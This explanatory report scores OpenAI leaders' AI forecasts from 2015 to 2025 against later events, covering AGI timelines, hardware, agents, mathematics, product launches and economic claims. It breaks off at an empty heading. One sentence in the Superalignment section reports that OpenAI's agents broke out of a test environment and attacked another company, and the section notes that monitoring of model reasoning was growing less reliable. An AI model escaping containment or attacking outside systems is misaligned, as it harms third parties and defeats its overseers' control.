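# OpenAI leaders' and staff's AI forecasts, 2015–2025, scored against outcomes

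## How can these forecasts be scored, and how did a private forecast of 2017 fare?

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Over the next ten years, its leaders made many forecasts about what AI would be able to do, how many people would use it, how it would change the economy, and when machines would outdo people at most work. Many of the dates they gave have passed, so one can now compare those forecasts with events up to December 2026.

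Six people made most of the forecasts that matter. Altman was co-chair at the start and became chief executive in 2019. Brockman was chief technology officer (Albanesius, 2017, *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Bot Beats Pro Gamers*) and became president in 2022. Sutskever led the research, later as chief scientist, until he left in May 2024. His successor, Jakub Pachocki, was already at OpenAI in 2017, when SlashGear's *OpenAI's Dota 2 Bot Defeats World's Best Pro Player* quoted him as a researcher on a game-playing system. Mira Murati joined in 2018, became chief technology officer in 2022 and left in September 2024. Kevin Weil arrived as chief product officer in June 2024. Only what these people said while they worked at OpenAI counts as a forecast, but their later remarks can serve as evidence of outcomes.

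Many of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a group that evaluates AI models, dates this wording to 2018 and notes that definitions vary between sources. A system that answers hard questions well but needs a person to direct it does not meet the charter's definition, and neither does one that excels in only a few professions. OpenAI's leaders have often used the term more loosely. The charter gives no date for AGI, only the remark that the timeline is uncertain.

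### Rules for scoring

A forecast is a hit if the event happened within the stated period, late if it happened after the deadline, and early if it happened before the period began, which means the speaker was too cautious. It is a miss if the deadline has passed and the event has not happened. It is partly met if a clear part of it came true in time and another part did not, and open if there is still time left. Some claims are not scorable because they are too vague or depend on a condition that was never met.

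The State of AI Report, an annual review that publicly grades its own predictions, uses a stricter scheme that counts a late event as a miss. It lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. But each of those predictions covers only a year. OpenAI's forecasts cover anything from a few weeks to many years, so it is useful to distinguish forecasts that were wrong about the event from those that were wrong only about the date. Lateness is still a failure, because anyone who relied on the date would have planned badly.

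Each claim is scored as the speaker worded it, hedges included. If nothing happens by 2020, "this will happen by 2020" is false, but "this could happen by 2020" is not. This rule is fair to careful speakers, but it also rewards people who say "could" out of habit, even when their listeners remember only the date.

A single score for each forecaster would be more useful than a list of verdicts, but the measures used in forecasting research require probabilities. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions, for example, come true about 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; lower is better. Almost nobody at OpenAI stated a probability. If a scorer translates their words into numbers, the result depends on the scorer's choices. Suppose a forecaster wrote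 that something "should" happen and it did not. That forecast scores 0.36 if "should" is read as 60%, but 0.81 if it is read as 90%.

A plain count of hits and misses has a different weakness, because nobody has a complete list of what these people said. The State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions a year, each with a deadline, before anyone knows the outcomes. OpenAI's leaders made their forecasts over ten years in interviews, posts and private messages, and people tend to quote the ones that turned out strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong. A percentage based on famous quotations therefore depends partly on which forecasts people remember. The difficulty of the claims also matters. The State of AI Report points out that someone who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen would score well and tell us nothing. One partial remedy is to score every checkable claim in a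 whole document, including the ones that nobody quotes.

Goals should be scored separately from other forecasts. When the head of research writes that his laboratory will build something by December, he can help make the statement true by moving people onto the project, or make it false by dropping the project for a better one. The result is good evidence of how well the laboratory estimates its own work, but weaker evidence of the speaker's judgement of the wider world. A claim about other companies' chips is a better test of that judgement.

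### Two emails to Elon Musk

Sutskever's emails to Musk of 12 June and 12 July 2017 are well suited to this kind of scoring. Musk was then OpenAI's co-chair and its most important donor. OpenAI (2024) published the emails, with some redactions, in a reply to Musk's lawsuit against the company. The June email is a progress report. The July email, titled "The business of building AGI", sets out what Sutskever thought it would take to build AGI. The two emails contain eleven claims about AI that can be checked against events, not counting hiring targets and some general remarks about impressive results to come.

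| Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve one-against-one Dota 2 (goal) | 12 July 2017 | Beat top professionals 7–11 August 2017 | Came late |
| One of three robot-hand feats, such as a one-handed Rubik's cube (goal) | December 2017 | Cube solved in October 2019, with frequent failures | Came late |
| Completely solve adversarial examples (goal) | End of August 2017 | Still unsolved in 2026 | Miss |
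| Deep-learning hardware 10 times faster each year | July 2021 to July 2022 | About 8 to 11 times in five years, per chip | Miss |
| AGI for under $10 billion of hardware | None | No AGI to price | Not scorable |
| Robotics completely solved | July 2020 | Not solved then or since | Miss |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | 2025–2026 | Came late |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | 2025–2026 | Came late |
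| Convincing chatbots, but none that passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Both parts held, on a generous reading | Hit |
| Enough compute overnight for a chance of AGI | July 2021 at the earliest | Depends on an unknown algorithm | Not scorable |
| The right algorithm within two to four further years | About 2023–2025 | No AGI by the end of 2025 | Miss |

The claims that came late took roughly two to five times as long as Sutskever allowed. Not one event arrived before he expected it.

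### The laboratory's own projects

Two teams of five usually play Dota 2, an online battle game, but professionals also compete one against one. Sutskever wrote on 12 June that OpenAI would solve the one-against-one version in a month. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) logs the program's progress by date. In early June it could beat a low-ranked tester, and on 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional. Between 7 and 10 August it beat several leading professionals. On 11 August, a month later than Sutskever had forecast, it won on stage against Dendi, a former world champion. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced the result the same day.

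That verdict depends on reading "solve" as "beat the best players". At the same tournament, OpenAI let visitors play more than 1,000 games against the program by any means they liked, and they found three kinds of trick that beat it. In one, the player lured dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing him around the map until the program's tower fell. On a strict reading, the game was still unsolved in August, but claims about game programs are normally about strength of play.

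The forecast about the robot hand fared worse. Sutskever promised at least one of three feats within six months: solving a Rubik's cube with one hand, spinning a pen, or rotating a pair of Chinese exercise balls. He also named the methods, a learning algorithm called HER and training in simulation. In July 2017 OpenAI solved the cube in simulation, but a year later its physical hand could manipulate only a plain block. The hand solved a real cube in October 2019, 22 months after the deadline, as OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) describes. It succeeded in 60% of attempts on scrambles that took 15 rotations to undo, and in 20% on the hardest ones. The work had been held up because friction and elasticity are difficult to model. OpenAI got past this with a new technique that kept making the simulated world more varied as the network improved.

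*Cube Controversy* reports that some critics thought even this announcement overstated the result, complaining that OpenAI had not really taught the robot to solve the cube. As OpenAI acknowledged in its footnotes, a conventional program worked out the moves, and the neural networks learned to carry them out with the hand. The objection matters little for the 2017 forecast, because Sutskever listed the cube as a feat of robotics.

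Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. A change to a photograph that no person would notice can make a classifier mistake a cat for a truck. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that OpenAI's defence was starting to work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and wrote that the laboratory would "completely solve" the problem by the end of August. Nine years later Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still called it a "decade long unsolved problem". They tested a standard network that classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly and 0% under attack. Defences have improved since 2017. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended models, and the most robust of them on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack.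 That is far from a complete solution, even for small pictures and a limited kind of alteration. Of the eleven claims, this one had the second-shortest deadline, after the Dota project's, and is the furthest from coming true.

### The three-year claims

The July email also makes four claims about the wider world, all for July 2020 and all using the word "should". The robotics claim was clearly wrong. Nine months before the deadline, OpenAI's robot hand still failed on four in ten of the easier Rubik's Cube scrambles, and no robot in 2026 can do the ordinary range of manual work.

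The theorem prediction is harder to judge because the verdict depends largely on what counts as AI. An automated prover had settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s, in 1996, and a search program resolved the last open case of Keller's conjecture in 2019, after mathematicians had reduced it to a finite check. If such programs count, the prediction came true on time but was hardly bold. But Sutskever was writing about neural networks, and by that standard it came true late, because learning systems proved long-open results only in 2025 and 2026. They also began to succeed consistently in programming contests in those years.

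The remaining claim is the only hit, and its second half deserves some credit. Sutskever expected convincing chatbots but thought none would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. By the summer of 2020, Google had presented Meena, Facebook had released BlenderBot and OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to its first outside users. All three could keep up an open-ended conversation for a while. Whether they were "convincing" is partly subjective, and a stricter scorer could count the claim as only partly met.

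### Hardware ten times faster every year

Sutskever saw good reason to believe that deep-learning hardware would become 10 times faster each year for four to five years, a total speedup of 10,000 to 100,000 times. He expected this to come from new chips that companies were building to run neural networks' many calculations in parallel, rather than from smaller transistors or faster clocks.

They did build them, but the gain was far smaller than 10,000-fold. NVIDIA's V100, which came out three weeks before the email, performs 1.2 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations a second, according to data from the research group Epoch AI. The H100, released in September 2022, performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴. That is about 8 times as many after a little over five years, or growth of some 50% a year. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted a trend to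 the company's datacenter chips and found that sixteen-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years. Over five years this gives a gain of 2^(5/1.43), or about 11 times. At that pace a 10,000-fold gain would take 19 years and arrive around 2036.

Some measures are more favorable to the forecast. The V100 was so new in July 2017 that many laboratories still used its predecessor, the P100, which lacked the special circuits for multiplying matrices. The gain from the P100 to the H100 is about 50 times over six years. A slide on the National Academies' website shows a 32-fold rise from the V100 to the H100 in the speed of running a finished model, but the later chip's figure relies on shorter, less precise numbers and on skipping zeros. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to comparisons that mix precisions, because shorter numbers do less and the shortening cannot continue for long. Even a 32-fold rise is less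 than a three-hundredth of the lower figure the forecast implies. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a less favorable measure, with 32-bit speed growing 10 times every 7.7 years, whereas Sutskever expected 10 times every year.

The forecast may have been partly influenced by the growth of computation in the largest AI training runs. In May 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that this computation had risen roughly tenfold a year, mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Faster chips played a smaller part. A laboratory that rents ten times as many chips gets ten times the computation at ten times the cost, but the hardware is no faster.

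The claim fails even when growth in spending is counted. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that each year the leading machines became 2.5 times as fast and their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold. Over five years, that makes them about 100 times as fast at about 25 times the cost.

### AGI by 2025, for under $10 billion

The date for AGI rested on the hardware claim. Sutskever observed that breakthroughs had come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He argued that researchers can't keep a longer experiment all in their heads and use a bigger model if an experiment takes less time, so hardware speed limits what they can discover. With hardware improving tenfold a year, each overnight experiment would "in as little as four years" use so much computation that a researcher with the right algorithm might wake up to AGI. He predicted that people would find that algorithm within two to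 four further years.

Four years from July 2017 is July 2021, and two to four more make 2023 to 2025. The first half of the claim cannot fail, because "in as little as" gives only an earliest date and "given the right algorithm" is a condition, but the second half can, since Sutskever wrote that finding the algorithm "will actually happen". Counted from the earliest date, it is a miss, because nothing at the end of 2025 met the charter's definition. A lenient reader could count from a later date because the computation was also late, but the forecast would then be useless because it would have no end date.

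Sutskever was also wrong about how AGI would be reached. He expected the algorithm to emerge from competition between many agents in a simulated world. The June email describes such self-play as "magical" because the opponents always provide a challenge of the right difficulty. A system trained through self-play did beat the Dota professionals, but the general-purpose systems of the following years grew out of models that learned to predict text, and neither email treats text prediction as a path to AGI.

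The forecast that AGI could "ultimately" be built for less than $10 billion in hardware has no deadline, so formally nothing can refute it. Someone may one day do cheaply what others first did at great expense. But the price depended on the same premise as the date. If chips had become 10,000 times faster at the same price, $10 billion in 2021 would have bought what $100 trillion bought in 2017. On the trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, with chip prices doubling about every five years, $10 billion in 2022 bought roughly what $55 billion had bought in 2017.

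Spending has since passed the figure. The most powerful AI supercomputer of March 2025, Colossus, belonged to Musk's company xAI and contained about $7 billion of hardware. At the growth rate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the leading machine would have passed $10 billion that autumn. Quartz (2026) reports an estimate of more than $400 billion for cumulative investment in Stargate, OpenAI's datacenter programme with Oracle and SoftBank. That sum covers far more than the chips for one system, and the datacenters also serve customers, so it is not the price of AGI. It does support another remark in the July email, that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially.

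### Were the forecasts marketing?

Critics often accuse AI companies of using forecasts as advertising. A firm that says its product will soon transform the world attracts investors, staff and press, and faces no penalty if the change doesn't come on time. OpenAI's publicity has drawn similar suspicion since at least its robot hand, when Liang and Kurenkov tried to separate "progress from PR" in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*.

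Sutskever's 2017 emails are a useful test because he wrote them to Musk and a few colleagues, not for the public, and they stayed private for seven years. The forecasts in them were not sober at all. On the simplest version of the charge, OpenAI's people say one thing to the press and believe another, which should make their private forecasts more sober than their public ones.

The private forecast came with a request for money, so it was not disinterested. The July email was a request to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them over the next year. It also included a proposal for exclusive access to the chips of Cerebras, a hardware startup, and a statement that the plan would ultimately need large amounts of capital. The June email had already included a request for ten times as many processors within two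 months. Musk answered the next day that they should work out the cheapest way to keep computing power from being a constraint. The claims about hardware, the $10 billion and the date of AGI all support the request, since they make the goal look near and affordable to Musk, who might pay for it. Sutskever's emphasis had also shifted. In February 2016 he had told Musk that large clusters of computers helped but mattered less than ideas. OpenAI's explanation is that its research in early 2017, on Dota in particular, showed how much computation it would need. That is plausible, but asking for money also gave OpenAI a reason to emphasize computation.

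The other claims fit the charge of salesmanship badly. Solving adversarial examples by the end of August would not have justified buying more processors, and within seven weeks Musk could see that it had not happened. The same is true of the Dota forecast. Someone inflating his prospects for a donor would do better to pick distant dates than ones that arrive before the next donation. Sutskever also volunteered that work on learning new games quickly was behind, that people could beat the Dota program by playing oddly, and that several key ideas for AGI were missing. Most likely, he believed what he wrote, and his wish for more hardware pushed him in the same direction as his optimism. His motive makes no difference to the score, but it affects how far one should trust the next forecast. If the errors came from salesmanship, a reader could correct for them by looking at what OpenAI's leaders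 told each other in private, but that would not have helped in this case.

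## Did the predicted abilities and products arrive on time?

By 2023 OpenAI was selling products, and its leaders were making public forecasts about models their own staff were building, usually only a year or two ahead. This should have been easier than what Sutskever attempted in 2017, and they did do better. Most of the predicted abilities arrived on time or within about a year, and mathematics arrived well ahead of schedule. The forecasts were less accurate about what companies would do with the models and how soon anyone would know how to keep them under control.

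### Agents in 2025

Altman made the best-known of these forecasts in his essay *Reflections*, which NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* dates to 6 January 2025. He wrote that the first agents "may" begin to "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

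Agents did arrive. OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser, in January, and deep research, which compiled reports from online sources, in February. It released Codex, which wrote and tested software, in May, and ChatGPT Agent, a general assistant that could browse and produce documents, in July. Businesses paid for such tools and used them for real work. If that counts as joining the workforce, which is a modest standard, this half of the forecast was correct.

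Few people used general-purpose agents. According to The Information, OpenAI wanted a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users to use ChatGPT Agent. At its peak, about four million paying subscribers used it, when ChatGPT had 680 million weekly users. A few months later the number was below one million, and OpenAI had halved the revenue it expected from agents in 2025, to $1.4 billion. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* quotes a less guarded version of the forecast from Weil, who said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT began "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotels. ChatGPT Agent could attempt both, but few people asked it to, so Weil's forecast is only partly met.

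The change in companies' output did not come in 2025, even at OpenAI, which had strong reasons to use its own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices outside customers pay. The change therefore came late, at least at the AI companies, but Altman wrote only that it "may" happen, so his statement was not false.

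METR's time horizons help explain the delay. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The longest in March 2025 was about an hour. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's later results for two OpenAI models, 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out that August. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5's horizon fell to 25 minutes, which is too short for a company to hand over much work to it.

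Progress then sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the record at about five hours in January 2026 and about 12 hours after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models.

The longer horizons are much less certain than the shorter ones. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. The November figure also comes from a new, harder set of tasks. Still, agents improved faster than the trend METR had published in March 2025, a doubling every seven months, which would have given only about seven hours by November 2026. Altman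 was wrong mainly about the year.

### PhD-level answers and programming contests

In June 2024, at Dartmouth College, Murati compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. She said PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks would arrive in the next couple of years. When the interviewer pressed her for a date, she said about a year and a half, or around December 2025.

Murati's prediction was correct. Three months after the talk, OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, beat experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In July 2025 another OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The prediction held largely because she qualified it with "for specific tasks". Doctoral students also have to find a question worth asking and work on it for years, and neither test measures that.

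Altman's forecast about programming was more specific. In Tokyo in February 2025, he said that o3 ranked about 175th in the world in competitive programming and an internal model about 50th, and he thought OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year. Weil went further in a podcast interview in March, saying that 2025 was the year AI would become permanently better than humans at programming, at least by competitive programming benchmarks.

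OpenAI entered two major programming finals that year. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July, contestants had ten hours for a single optimization problem with no perfect answer. Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, won, scoring almost 10% higher than OpenAI's model, which came second. In September an OpenAI system attempted the problems of the ICPC World Finals, the university championship, within the same five hours as the students. It solved all 12, one more than the best human team.

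Altman's forecast was partly met. OpenAI had the best result at one final and the second-best at the other, but it announced no first place in the rankings he had been quoting. Weil's forecast was also partly met, because a model lost to a human in July and so had not yet passed humans for good. Both men were far closer than Sutskever, who had expected consistent contest wins by 2020.

Ordinary software work differs from contest programming. A contest problem is short and completely specified, and a computer judges the answer within seconds. A company's programmers have to work out what the code should do and fit it into a large system that other people wrote. In a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. Those tools are now out of date, but the trial covers part of the year Weil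 was talking about. If he meant programming in general, as many listeners understood him, he was wrong about 2025. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that even in November 2026, OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

### Discoveries came early

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". Five months later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said the company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was also "pretty confident" of "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond, though it added that it could be wrong.

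Both forecasts for 2026 are hits, but AI had arguably already made the kind of small discoveries they predicted. In May 2025, before Altman's essay, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply certain small matrices in fewer steps than any known method. Later in November, OpenAI published case studies in which GPT-5 helped scientists reach new results. Experts checked its work for invented citations and for proofs that only looked right.

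The results of October 2026 were much more important. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science since 2002. Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless a whole class of notoriously hard problems turns out to be easy. The same release included a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture of 1991, about how sharply waves can focus. That result settles the restriction and Kakeya conjectures, two other famous problems in analysis, in every dimension. The proof checker Lean verified a formal version of the proof.

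Mathematicians would not call these discoveries very small. They came about 15 months before the start of 2028, so the more significant discoveries OpenAI had forecast arrived early. The company had forecast very small discoveries for 2026, and a university or government that believed it would have prepared for only minor discoveries that year. An early arrival doesn't contradict the forecast if "2028 and beyond" only named a time by which OpenAI felt sure, but the contrast with 2026 suggests that it meant more than that.

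A better defence is that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a proof line by line, which makes it easy to train a model on proofs and to trust the result. A new drug needs years of trials however quickly someone thinks of it. OpenAI had named drug development and materials science among the fields AI would speed up, and a reader could reasonably still be waiting for progress there. Even so, OpenAI badly underestimated what its own research would achieve in less than a year, and a company that used forecasts only to advertise itself is unlikely to have made that mistake.

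Altman also wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. This forecast is still open, but it is almost too vague to fail because factory robots have done real tasks for decades.

### The research intern

On 28 October 2025, Altman and Pachocki presented two goals in a livestream. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the goals were a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Altman as saying, "We may totally fail at this goal".

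On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, a research intern. It defined this as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set the goal itself, and it now also supplied the definition and the measurements. In 2025 it had described an intern that would significantly accelerate human research, which is a harder test than completing tasks. In September 2026 it warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its figures on agent use.

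The most quoted of those figures is that the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took this to mean that agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day. But the figure measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea counts as much as one that solves the problem in the same time. OpenAI also disclosed that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need help too and the definition includes human direction, but "automated" somewhat overstates the agents' independence.

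METR's 27-hour horizon partly supports it, since that is in the range of "a few days", at least for tasks with checkable answers and at a 50% success rate. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the tests useful, though the newest models had improved from clearly below METR's standard to borderline above it.

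OpenAI's own later data also suggest that performance on tidy tasks can overstate what a model does in an office. According to Udinmwen, in November its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the horizon at 80% success extrapolated from METR's chart is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data. His ratio is rough because he infers the METR horizon from a different index of model ability.

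OpenAI met the goal by its own definition, but only partly met it if an intern has to be someone you can leave alone for three days and usually get finished work from. The Information quotes Noam Brown as saying that he would choose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, but he is a senior researcher at the company and so not a neutral judge.

Outside evaluators can assess a lab's progress. Anthropic showed METR internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's conclusion as capabilities advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, however.

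The 2028 goal can't be scored yet, but OpenAI has already changed its wording. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research may be done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder, in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, interpreted this as a retreat from full autonomy. In September, OpenAI again spoke of an automated researcher by that date. The fair test in 2028 will be whether OpenAI has the system it described in October 2025, one that runs research projects on its own.

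### Superalignment

OpenAI already planned to automate safety research in 2023. That July, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced the Superalignment team. Its goal was to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field to follow human intentions. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and let it do much of the work. OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

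The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. In September 2026 OpenAI still cited the idea of using AI to align AI as a reason for building an automated researcher, but conceded that it did not yet know how to get safely to aligned AI that improves itself.

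Pachocki was blunter the same day, writing, according to Kahn, that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also warned that reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, one of the main safety checks, was becoming less reliable. That summer OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI had paused some of its training in response.

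The four years end in July 2027, so the deadline has not passed. OpenAI will very probably miss the goal, because only seven months remain and its chief scientist describes the problem as unsolved.

### Release dates

Product promises are goals, mostly short-range ones. OpenAI kept more of them than its reputation for delay would suggest, partly because it usually promised products in "weeks" or "months" rather than on a specific day. Altman first promised an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, within months. He postponed it twice, but it still arrived in that time. GPT-5 came out on time, but its launch went badly, as Fortune reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up'* (2025).

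The longest delay was on a promise Altman made privately to OpenAI's board. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the email of 1 October 2022, which came out in Musk's lawsuit. Altman wrote that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do it "soon, before Stability or someone else does". Meta's LLaMA was running on people's laptops by March 2023, but OpenAI took 34 months from the email to release such a model.

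| Product | Promise | Release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-class model for home computers | October 2022: "soon", before competitors | August 2025 | Came late |
| Sora, a video generator | March 2024 (Murati): within the year | 9 December 2024 | Hit |
| Advanced voice mode | May 2024: first users within weeks | 30 July 2024 for a small group, late September for all Plus subscribers | Came late |
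| o3-mini, a small reasoning model | December 2024: around the end of January | 31 January 2025 | Hit |
| GPT-5 | February 2025: within months | 7 August 2025 | Hit |
| Open-weight reasoning model | March 2025: in the coming months | 5 August 2025 | Hit |

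## Did the predicted users, revenue and economic changes arrive?

Altman published his broadest economic forecasts on 16 March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT came out, in an essay called *Moore's Law for Everything*. The title refers to the chip industry's long-running pattern of doubling the power of chips for the same price about every two years. Altman (2021) thought AI could similarly lower the price of nearly everything. In his rough timetable, "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. Within ten, they would do assembly-line work and "maybe even become companions". In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries.

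### Law, medicine and the order of events

The five-year deadline passed in March 2026. By then, millions of people were asking chatbots about their symptoms, and OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health, a section of the chatbot for medical questions, in January. Law firms were paying for tools such as Harvey, which reads and summarizes contracts. If the forecast was that the public and professionals would use AI for these things, it came true years early, because GPT-4 could already do both in 2023.

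Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed predictions, marks the same forecast as wrong because no system does this work reliably at a professional standard without human oversight. By that standard, the forecast was wrong. Lawyers are still responsible for what they file, and courts have fined some for submitting citations that a chatbot invented. OpenAI tells people not to use ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment. Utah came closest to an exception in January 2026, when it let a system from the startup Doctronic renew some prescriptions, but doctors were to check the first 250 in each class of drugs.

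The looser reading fits Altman's words better, since he wrote nothing about supervision. But the strict reading matters for the rest of his argument, because he expected the price of many kinds of labor to fall toward zero, and a lawyer who has to check every page still charges for the time. The website also counts the assembly-line and companion claims against him, although their deadline is 2031.

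The ten-year claim about assembly lines is still unresolved. The ten-year claim about companions was barely a forecast, because Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend, had been available since 2017.

Altman got the order wrong. He expected robots to take over factory jobs first and scientific discoveries to come last, after 2031. But the mathematical proofs of 2026 came more than four years before that, and robots still cannot take over most factory jobs.

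In April 2022, when OpenAI presented an image generator, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *DALL•E 2*, that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical labor first, then cognitive work, and perhaps someday creative work. It now looked, he wrote, as if the change would go "in the opposite order". On Joe Rogan's podcast in October 2023, he counted himself among the people who had been wrong. In PowerfulJRE's clip *OpenAI CEO on Artificial Intelligence Changing Society*, he says that ten years earlier he would have expected AI to drive trucks and do factory work first, and to prove theorems or write code only much later, if ever. He now thought AI would do creative work first, then coding, then other cognitive work, and that humanoid robots were furthest away.

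Both times, Altman said the mistaken belief was common about ten years earlier, but his own 2021 essay still contained half of it. The essay correctly put law and medicine ahead of factory work, but still put science after it. The order he gave Rogan has held up better, at least in that software had changed a great deal by 2026 and manual work very little.

### The $13,500 payment

The essay also contains a plan for sharing out the wealth. Large companies would hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The money would go to every American adult through an American Equity Fund. Altman put the value of US companies at $50 trillion and of private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in ten years. He then took off 15% because the tax itself would make companies and land less valuable. With 250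 million adults, the yearly payment comes to

($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 × 0.025 ÷ 250 million = $13,600.

Altman wrote "about $13,500", so his arithmetic holds. But nobody can score the payment, because Congress never passed the tax and Altman did not predict that it would. He called the plan a conversation starter.

His assumptions about growth and prices can be checked without the law, though both run to 2031. Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7% a year, or about 39% from the day of the essay to the end of 2025. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 73% over that period, from near 3,960 to near 6,850. Altman deserves only a little credit, since he used the average of the past century. Part of the rise reflects investors' hopes for AI earnings, which could fade before 2031.

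So far, prices have moved in the opposite direction from Altman's forecast. He wrote that $13,500 would buy much more in 2031 than in 2021, because technology would have "greatly reduced the cost of goods and services". US consumer prices rose by more than a fifth between March 2021 and the end of 2025, so $13,500 bought roughly what $11,000 had bought in March 2021. Most of that inflation had little to do with AI, but the forecast was about what people would pay, whatever the cause. Altman also asked readers to imagine housing, food and education halving in price every two years. At that rate, they would have been about 80% cheaper by the end of 2025.

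Altman expected growth to be "extremely rapid" once AI started to arrive. The US economy grew by between 2% and 3% a year after inflation from 2022 to 2025, which is an ordinary rate. The claim cannot be scored because Altman never explained what would count as AI starting to arrive. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 counts, the predicted growth had not followed by 2025.

### The price of AI

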